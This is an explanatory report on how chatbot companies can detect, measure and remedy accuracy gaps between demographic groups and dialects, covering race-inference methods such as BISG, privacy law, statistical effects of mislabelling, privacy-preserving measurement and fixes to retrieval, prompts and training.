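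Volunteers are not a random sample, because people who distrust technology companies rarely join panels. Volunteers who know that someone will grade their conversations may also type more carefully, which could hide the dialect errors the company is looking for. Asking for conversations from before they joined would help with the careful typing but would not make the sample more representative.

### Asking every user

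A company can also put an optional question in its account settings. LinkedIn runs a voluntary survey of this kind. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its American members.

Even at a six percent response rate, a chatbot with a million American users would get 60,000 answers, including about 3,000 from a group that made up 5% of users, if every group were equally willing to reply. But people who answer may differ from people who don't. LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically. The corrected estimates showed the right direction of bias, but their size was hard to calibrate. A chatbot company could at least compare respondents with non-respondents on something it records for everyone, such as how often they rephrase a question.

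### Estimating race from surnames and addresses

Census figures show each neighborhood's racial makeup, as well as its income and schooling, which surname lists don't include. A company that knows where its users live can compare answer quality between neighborhoods without assigning individual users to groups. The comparison is crude because it groups graduates in less-educated neighborhoods with their less-educated neighbors.

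Adding surnames gives better estimates of race. For CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), researchers tested the methods on 190,435 mortgage applicants who had reported their race. These are the correlations between estimated and reported race, where 1 would be perfect:

| Group | Address only | Surname only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
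| Hispanic | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Native American | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The combined method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which the government used against Ally. Its formula is:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here *r* is a racial or ethnic group, *s* a surname and *g* an area. The calculation multiplies the share of people with that surname who belong to the group by the share of the group that lives in the area, then divides the result by the sum of the same products for all groups.

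Take someone called Smith who lives in California. About 22.2% of Americans named Smith are Black, and 6.03% of Black adults live in California. The products for all six census groups add up to 0.0806, so:

P(Black | Smith, California) = 0.222 × 0.0603 ÷ 0.0806 ≈ 16.6%

The probability falls from 22.2% because about 12% of all American adults live in California, but only 6% of Black American adults do. In practice, the CFPB used the few blocks around an address instead of a whole state where it could.

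The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. This isn't true, because relatives often live near each other. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) shows that the assumption biases the estimates for minorities, and proposes a correction.

### Recent evidence on the errors

Surname changes at marriage cause some of the largest errors in inferring race from names. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, tested a version of BISG that also uses first names on voters in six states that record race. It correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women. Many of the misclassified women had taken the surname of a husband of another race. Among Hispanic women in North Carolina who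 had changed their surname and shared the new one with a partner of another race, the method correctly classified 10.9% using the new surname and 50.6% using the earlier one.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, compared estimated with reported race for about 1.85 million North Carolina voters. About 74% of the voters labelled Black by the estimates were Black, and the estimates identified about 65% of all Black voters. The researchers then assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for their zip code, age and gender. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' by reported race, but $3.42 higher by estimated race. The gap was larger by estimated race because both the labelling errors and the premiums varied with the racial and economic make-up of neighborhoods.

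In small-business lending, the errors had the opposite effect, so no standard correction would fix both results. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues found in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* that BISG reduced the measured racial gap in loan approvals by 43%.

In the CFPB's mortgage data, counting applicants as Black when their estimated probability of being Black met an 80% cut-off would have identified only 39% of Black applicants. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) warns that both cut-offs and weighting by probability can give the wrong estimate of the gap between groups, however much data there is.

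Better software can reduce the errors. *LSTM+Geo with xgBoost Filtering* (Chalavadi, Pastor and Leitch, 2025) reports that a neural network was 88.7% accurate on a large set of voters, compared with 82.9% for BISG, though the network, like BISG, needs a name and a neighborhood.

### Why most chat services lack the inputs

BISG needs a surname, but many chatbot users give at most a first name. Eloundou and colleagues note that names do not reliably reveal demographic traits. First names are more useful for inferring gender. Economists used them to estimate that roughly 80% of ChatGPT's weekly users in early 2023 had typically male names (Harvard Gazette, 2025).

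The address is usually the bigger obstacle. An internet connection often reveals only a user's city, and the CFPB discarded anyone it couldn't place within a zip code. Paying subscribers may supply a full name and billing address, but they are probably wealthier than other users. BISG also relies on American census tables, so it doesn't work for users outside the United States. A bank or shop that already has its customers' names and addresses can infer group membership much more easily than the provider of a general chatbot.

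### Guessing from how people write

Every chatbot company has its users' conversations, at least for a time. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) had the language model Kimi read the conversations in PRISM and choose each user's age group, gender, race, religion, marital status, education and command of English. *Inferential Privacy Leakage* asked Llama 3.3 70B to infer users' age, gender and country from text that the same model had judged not to disclose such things. Deleting names and explicit statements therefore doesn't settle the privacy question.

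A model may also produce a label when it has no evidence. *DAIQ* (2025) asked models to infer a writer's race, gender and social class from a single question that contained no information about these traits. The right response is to decline, since any label would be a stereotype. A company that uses a model to label users should let it answer "unknown".

Labels inferred from topics can also make the comparison circular. Suppose a model labels a user as an immigrant because she asks a tax chatbot about income from two countries. These questions are harder to answer, so the "immigrant" group will get more wrong answers even if immigrants and other users ask equally hard questions on average.

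### What privacy law allows

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of special categories of data, such as ethnicity, and can also cover inferences. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner counted as processing sensitive data, because the name could reveal the official's sexual orientation. Article 9 probably also applies to a company that estimates ethnicity from surnames or dialect.

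Explicit consent is one legal ground for using such data, and it suits panels and optional questions. It works badly for estimating users' ethnicity, because a company that can ask for consent can ask about ethnicity directly. The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* provides another route, but for systems that are not high-risk, it covers only biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The EU's data protection bodies had urged legislators to keep this permission narrow, according to National Law Review's *EDPB-EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation* (2026).

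Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 is more permissive. It lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation without consent to monitor equality of treatment, provided they don't use the data to make decisions about particular people. Individuals can tell an organisation to stop processing their data for this purpose. A bank that compares its customers' outcomes under the Consumer Duty could rely on this provision.

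The United States has no general federal privacy statute, but many states have their own. Several, including Virginia and Colorado, generally require consent before a company processes data revealing racial or ethnic origin. These laws often exempt internal research to improve a product, and a company could argue that looking for answer-quality gaps qualifies. LinkedIn has been more cautious and leaves residents of certain states out of its measurements because of local privacy laws, Osoba and colleagues report. In lending, the CFPB signalled in its 2026 rule that creditors may still analyse proxies to check their own compliance, according to Husch Blackwell.

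### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose a chatbot's true accuracy is 95% for the larger group and 92% for the smaller one. Of the users labelled as the smaller group, 80% belong to it. Of those labelled as the larger group, 5% really belong to the smaller. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with answer quality, the measured accuracies are:

- Labelled as the smaller group: 0.80 × 92% + 0.20 × 95% = 92.6%
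- Labelled as the larger group: 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 92% = 94.85%

The measured gap is 2.25 points instead of 3. The company can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by the difference between the two shares: 2.25 ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 3.

Recovering the lost precision requires a larger sample. The sample needed for 80% power is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so a drop in the gap from 3 to 2.25 multiplies the required sample by about (3 ÷ 2.25)² ≈ 1.8. The full formula gives a slightly smaller increase, from 1,060 graded answers per group to about 1,820.

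Real labels can be less accurate than this. Among the Black and white voters in Xin and colleagues' data, about 77% of those labelled Black and 11% of those labelled white were Black. With labels like these, a three-point gap would appear to be only about two points, and the company would need more than twice as many answers to detect it.

### How dialect labels exaggerate a gap

Now suppose the company labels users by dialect. Its chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly in standard English and 85% in the dialect, whoever is asking. The larger group never writes in the dialect, and the smaller group does so in 30% of its questions. The smaller group's true accuracy is again 92%:

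0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 85% = 92%

If a company counts every question in the dialect as coming from the smaller group and every other question as coming from the larger group, it will measure 85% against 95%, a gap of ten points, when the true gap between the groups is three. Checking the dialect labels would reveal no mistake, because every question with that label does come from the smaller group. The measured gap is too large because the labeled questions are the ones the chatbot handles worst, and the smaller group's other questions are counted as the larger group's.

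The ten-point figure is still a useful measure of how the chatbot handles the dialect, and the company should report it as such. As with Rufus, estimating the gap between groups also requires knowing how often each group writes in the dialect, which the company could learn from a volunteer panel.

### Measuring without seeing the labels

Companies have found ways to compare groups without building a list of users' races. In 2022 Meta invited Instagram users in the United States to state their race or ethnicity in a survey run by an outside company. Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy* (2022) describes how it avoided seeing the answers:

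1. The survey company stored each answer under a random number, without the person's account name.
2. It split each answer into pieces that meant nothing separately. A 1 for "yes" might become 17, −9 and −7.
3. It gave the pieces to different outside institutions, including three universities, and deleted the original answers within 30 days of doing so.
4. Meta sent these institutions encrypted scores showing how its system had treated each respondent.
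5. They returned only a total for each group, with a little random noise to protect individuals.

LinkedIn does the whole calculation inside the company but divides it between two teams. One has an estimate of each member's race, mostly from BISG, and the other has data on how well a product served each member. The teams match their records using encrypted member numbers, then delete the numbers. The first team combines the race estimates with the product data, which stay encrypted, and the second can decrypt only the totals. LinkedIn also changes about 5% of the self-reported answers at random before using them, so nobody can be sure what any one member said.

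Osoba and colleagues used this system to compare how well a recommendation tool served six racial and ethnic groups, and found no significant differences. The test was fairly weak, because LinkedIn counts a difference as significant only when the confidence intervals don't overlap, and two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant if tested directly. Every group's score was also below 80% of the score for the tool's full test population, probably because the measurement left out so many members.

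The two designs suit different laws. Article 4a bars other parties from accessing sensitive data. LinkedIn's design meets this requirement more clearly than Meta's, although Meta could argue that an unreadable fragment gives nobody access to the data.

A simpler safeguard is to report only on large groups. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* describes a study of ChatGPT's users that used a "clean room", a secure environment that released results only for groups of 100 or more. In *Signals individual data* (2026), OpenAI now regularly publishes figures on where people use ChatGPT and what they use it for. It could report error rates in a similar way if it graded a sample of the answers.

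### Whether monitoring requires profiling

To compare groups, a company has to sort users into them, and many users would not want a chatbot company to estimate their ethnicity. Osoba and colleagues, who built a system that does this, warn that someone might identify individuals from the totals, that the company might later use the data to discriminate, and that users might lose trust in the company. These harms are worst for the people the measurement is meant to protect. Courts and government agencies can also demand stored data, so an undocumented immigrant may have more to fear from a record of her probable nationality than from a few wrong answers about tax.

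Osoba and colleagues reply that without measurement, important biases would go undetected and unfixed. Encryption and prompt deletion can also limit what a company learns about any one person. A company whose chatbot already remembers personal details can't very convincingly cite privacy as its reason for never checking whether those details make the answers worse.

The objection is persuasive against permanent labels and guesses based on private conversations. It does not apply to matched prompts, which involve no users, and applies only weakly to a panel of people who agreed to take part. Together, matched prompts and a panel can find a gap caused by dialect or stated identity and show roughly how many people it affects. A company needs to estimate group membership for all its users mainly when it has to count those who were harmed, for example to compensate them. It can make the estimates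 for that purpose and then delete them.

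## Responding to a gap

When monitoring flags a possible gap, a company has to establish whether it is real, what causes it and who can fix it. Not every company has a plan for this. At the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, one participant said it was unclear what to do once monitoring detects an anomaly. Another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

### Checking that the gap is real

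Suppose a company runs a tax chatbot on another company's model, and its routine matched-prompt test of 400 question pairs finds 95% accuracy in standard English and 90% in African American English. The company should first repeat the test with new questions. A gap large enough to trigger a follow-up is often partly due to chance, so the second estimate will usually be smaller and more reliable. If 600 new pairs give 95% and 91%, with a margin of error of about two points on the difference, the gap is real and the best estimate of its size is four points rather than the original five.

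Specialists should then regrade the pairs in which the automated grader passed one answer and failed the other, because a grader that misreads dialect can create a false gap. Regrading 42 such pairs takes about a day.

If the alarm came from live conversations, the company also has to check how much of the gap comes from differences in what people ask. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) compared matched questions with ones that real patients had asked. They studied six retrievers, programs that search a collection for documents relevant to a question. Each retriever had to find a doctor's reply to a patient's question among 112,165 replies from an online advice service. It scored 1 for ranking the right reply first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

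Rewriting standard English questions in African American English lowered the average score by 0.02 to 0.05. The score would fall by 0.05 if the right reply dropped from first to second place in a tenth of searches. The gap was typically about 1.7 times as large between questions that real patients had written in the two dialects. Some of the extra gap probably came from subject matter, because the patients had also asked about different things. Words such as "periods" and "baby" were more common in the African American English questions.

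### Finding the cause

A chatbot is more than a model. Harvey and colleagues point out that developers add instructions, training examples and content moderation, and many chatbots also search documents or use stored details about the user. To find the faulty part, the company can follow their advice to change one at a time, and repeat the matched prompts after each change:

| Part of the chatbot | How to check it | Who can usually change it |
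|---|---|---|
| Model | Ask the model directly, without the rest of the chatbot | Provider |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | Replace it with a minimal one | Deployer |
| Retrieval step | Supply the right document by hand | Whoever runs the search, often the deployer |
| Safety filter | Switch it off in a test copy, or check which replies it blocked | Provider, unless the deployer added the filter |
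| Stored user profile | Repeat the test with an empty profile | Whoever runs the memory feature |

Suppose the tax company supplies the right documents by hand, and accuracy becomes 96% in standard English and 95% in the dialect. The gap has shrunk from four points to one, so the document search accounts for about three points. Retraining the model would have been expensive and would not have fixed the main cause.

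Parts can also interact. A model might handle dialect well until the system prompt includes an instruction to refuse unclear questions. If no single change removes the gap, the company should try changing two parts together. It should also vary typos separately from dialect, because Harvey and colleagues found that typos made the dialect problems in Amazon's Rufus worse.

When the gap depends on what users say about themselves, the model may contain the information needed for the right answer and still give the wrong one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, trained simple classifiers to tell true answers from false ones using the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. The best classifiers were right 86% to 87% of the time whichever identity the user stated, while the accuracy of the model's own answers varied by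 up to 3.8 percentage points. This suggests that controlling how identity enters the prompt might close such a gap, and that training the model on more facts would not.

### What deployers need from providers

A deployer can rewrite its system prompt, improve its own search, supply fewer profile details or pass more questions to staff. It usually can't retrain the model or change its built-in refusals. If the gap comes from the model itself, the deployer has to switch to another model or persuade the provider to fix it.

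A deployer is in a much stronger position if its contract gives it:

- logs showing the model version, system prompt, retrieved documents, profile details and filter decision behind each answer
- permission to run automated tests and show the results to regulators
- notice of model updates, and access to the old version for long enough to compare the two
- the provider's own accuracy figures for different dialects and languages
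- a named contact and a deadline for answering reports of a gap

Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Matched prompts avoid this problem because they contain nothing about real users. The deployer can send the provider the 42 pairs on which the answers differed so that the provider can reproduce the fault.

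A small deployer may not be able to negotiate any of these terms. It can still run matched prompts through the ordinary chat window and limit the harm while it waits for a fix, for example by sending questions about filing deadlines to staff.

### Removing identity signals from the question

Zhang and colleagues tested a method that a deployer could use without changing the model. It has three stages:

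1. A program finds statements of identity in the question. A language model then judges whether removing each one would change the information needed for a correct answer.
2. The language model deletes the irrelevant statements, and the chatbot answers the remaining question.
3. If the company wants personalised replies, the model adjusts the style of the answer for the user. A final check compares the meaning with the neutral answer, which the user receives instead if the two differ.

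The researchers tested the first two stages on three open-weight models, using 18 identities that covered education, religion, race, career, age and gender. The four sets of questions covered common misconceptions, general knowledge, ambiguous questions and harmful requests. They measured bias as the average distance between each identity's score and the mean score for all identities.

Zhang and colleagues report that bias fell by an average of 77% compared with unprotected models, and by 45% compared with models instructed to ignore identity. The reductions for individual models and question sets ranged from 51% to 94%, with a simple average of about 69%. Most of the original differences were small. On the misconceptions questions, Llama's average distance fell from 0.89 percentage points to 0.15. The largest fall was on general knowledge in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, from 4.48 points to 0.25,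 but the simple instruction alone reduced the distance to 0.61.

Llama's answers did not get noticeably worse. It answered 80.5% of the misconception questions correctly with the method and 80.3% when users stated no identity. The simple instruction was less reliable and increased bias by 32% on harmful requests.

The method works only on identities that users state. It would not help someone whose dialect the chatbot misreads. A chatbot with a memory feature would need to filter its stored profiles in the same way. Each question needs at least one extra call to a language model, which adds cost and delay. The researchers did not test commercial models such as ChatGPT.

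### Cues that should change the answer

Deleting every mention of identity would make some answers wrong or dangerous. A 75-year-old who asks whether daily ibuprofen is safe needs an answer that accounts for age, because the risk of stomach bleeding rises with age. Age is irrelevant if the same person asks about the boiling point of water. Tang and colleagues give sickle cell disease, which is more common in some groups than others, as a reason a patient's background can matter.

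Zhang and colleagues' relevance check handles many such cases. When someone introduces herself as a high school student and asks about the covenant for Jewish males, the method deletes "high school student" and keeps "Jewish". Two of the researchers checked 500 rewritten questions and agreed with 98.8% of them. In one of the mistakes, the method removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair.

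Deleting a relevant detail can make medical advice unsafe, while keeping an irrelevant one may leave a small bias, so the method has the model keep a detail when its relevance is unclear. For medical or legal questions, a specialist should also decide which details matter, because a model may have learned outdated practice, such as using race to estimate kidney function.

The company's tests must make the same distinction. If a user's stated age should change the answer, the two versions of a prompt need separate answer keys. Otherwise the test will count a medically appropriate difference as a gap.

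### Remedies for a dialect gap

Translating questions into standard English before searching is simple but may do little. Tang and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rewrite 647 real questions from African American English into standard English. Three of the six retrievers tested then found the right reply more easily, but the other three, including OpenAI's, did not improve significantly.

Grammar may have caused little of the gap in those three retrievers, and the patients' questions may have differed in other ways. Or the translation may have lost or distorted medical details. Tang and colleagues put more weight on dialect, because artificial rewriting had lowered every retriever's score. But they concede that errors in the artificial questions probably exaggerated the effect. One question began "Hi docta, how might can that renal functions be monitored".

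Better instructions can also narrow the gap. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested a combination of instructions on older models, such as telling the model to recognise dialect and to answer as an expert teacher. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 78.8% on questions in African American English and from 82.5% to 83.6% on those in standard English, so the gap fell from 10.7 points to 4.8. A current model with a gap of about three points has less room to improve, but a deployer can try new instructions in an afternoon.

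Training on dialect text is a job for the provider, or for a deployer that runs an open-weight model. Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, trained three small models on text from 18 varieties of English and then on ordinary instructions. These are their scores on language-understanding tasks before and after:

| Model | Standard English | African American English | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
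| Qwen3 8B | 68.4 → 64.0 | 56.1 → 65.6 | 12.3 → −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 → 49.3 | 43.2 → 43.8 | 9.7 → 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8 → 50.8 | 52.8 → 43.7 | 10.0 → 7.1 |

Only Qwen improved much in African American English. All three models got worse at it after training on the dialect text alone, then recovered fully or partly after the instruction training. It is therefore unclear how much the dialect text helped. Qwen's score on a separate reasoning test also fell from 70.0 to 53.7, but a further round of training raised it to 74.2.

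A company could also train a separate model for each region's dialects. In *INDIC DIALECT* (2026), this raised a small model's scores on multiple-choice questions by one to five points over a single model for 11 Indian dialects. The company would then need to identify the dialect each user writes in to choose the right model.

A provider could also adjust a model's internal activity with the method that *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes. This improved the match with the user's dialect about twice as much as the best alternative, though it did not necessarily improve accuracy. The alternatives included instructions and further training.

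### Changing refusals and passing questions to staff

If the gap consists of refusals, the company should read them before it loosens any rule. Most of Gemma's unequal refusals, for example, were evasions that a safety rule about dangerous topics would not have caused. The company should test any new rule on harmful requests as well as harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues' method passed such a test, since Llama refused about 99% of harmful requests with or without it.

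Passing questions to staff works best when the chatbot's confidence scores are low for the questions it gets wrong. Suppose it gives wrong answers to 80 of 1,000 questions in dialect. The company sends the 100 questions with the lowest scores to staff, who answer them all correctly. If these include 40 of the 80 errors, accuracy rises from 92% to 96%. The other 40 errors remain because their scores were too high for the questions to be sent to staff.

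Those 100 users also have to wait for a person. If the chatbot passes on only 30 of every 1,000 questions in standard English, the company has narrowed the gap in accuracy but created a gap in speed. The company should therefore record waiting times for each group too, since slower service was one of the complaints against State Farm.

### Closing a gap by making answers worse

A company can close any gap by lowering everyone's quality to that of the worst-served group. Suppose a chatbot answers 9,500 questions in standard English with 95% accuracy and 500 in dialect with 92% accuracy. If the company lowers accuracy in standard English to 92%, the gap disappears, but standard English users get 285 more wrong answers and dialect users still get 40.

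A company that monitors only the gap can accidentally narrow it by making answers worse for everyone. In Painter and colleagues' experiment, Gemma's scores fell by 12.0 points in standard English and 9.1 in African American English, so the gap narrowed by almost three points. Zhang and colleagues' measure of bias has the same weakness, because a model that answered every question wrong for everyone would get a perfect score of zero, so they also reported accuracy separately.

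A company should approve a fix only if it improves answers for the worse-served group and keeps any decline in answer quality for other users within a limit the company set in advance. Deliberately making answers worse could count as deception under the FTC's proposed accuracy statement.

### The fear of creating evidence

Rao and colleagues cite legal exposure as one reason AI companies keep information to themselves. Legal exposure also gives companies a reason not to test for gaps, especially where claimants must prove intent, because it is hard to accuse a company of deliberately leaving a gap in place if it never measured one.

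American law only partly protects a company's monitoring results from disclosure in a lawsuit. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that it doesn't cover the underlying facts. A separate rule protects material that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit, but routine monitoring is unlikely to qualify. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, although a law firm had supervised the work, because the bank would have wanted a similar report even without a lawsuit. The self-test privilege for lenders does not extend to ordinary chatbots.

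The law gives companies some encouragement to fix the gaps they find. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally stops claimants from using a later fix to prove that a company was at fault, but many courts don't extend this protection to the investigation that led to the fix.

Ignorance is still a poor defence, because some laws cover unintended effects and outsiders can find a gap anyway, as the Rufus audit showed. The authorities also faulted Rite Aid and Earnest for failing to test. A company that gets a warning and then stops testing is in a worse position. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated deliberately avoiding the truth as the same as knowing it.

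This argument is strongest for banks, hospitals, public bodies and companies that advertise their accuracy. An American company that offers a general chatbot and makes no such promises may still reduce its legal risk by not testing, and only a duty to monitor would reliably change that. A company that does test should assume that a court will read the results. It should keep them as ordinary business records and ask its lawyers separately what the results mean. It must not delete them once it expects a lawsuit.

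### A sample monitoring record

A monitoring record should let an outsider follow the case from the test to the decision. The tax company's record might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What did we test? | Tax chatbot, model version 4.2, system prompt 17. We used 600 new question pairs in standard and African American English, checked by speakers of the dialect. Specialists regraded 42 pairs. |
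| On whom? | No real users, so the test doesn't show how many customers got wrong answers. A volunteer panel starts in September. |
| How often? | Every three months and after each update. This was an extra test after the alarm on March 3. |
| What did we find? | 95% correct in standard English and 91% in the dialect, a gap of 4.0 points (margin of error 2.1). With the right documents supplied by hand, the gap was 1.0 point. |
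| Who decided? | The head of customer service chose on March 20 to change the search. She rejected retraining because the search caused most of the gap. |
| What changed? | The chatbot now searches with both the user's wording and a standard English version. On 600 further pairs, it got 95.5% and 94.5% right, a gap of 1.0 point (margin of error 1.6). |

The remaining gap could be anywhere from zero to 2.6 points, so the company should keep the case open until it has tested more questions. If it decides to leave a gap in place, it should record the person responsible, the fixes they considered and what each would have cost. In the EU, it should also record whether the gap requires an incident report.

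Workshop participants asked Rao and colleagues how to keep documentation up to date as systems change. The simplest way is to have the testing software fill in the date, model version and system prompt automatically, so nobody has to reconstruct them after a complaint.
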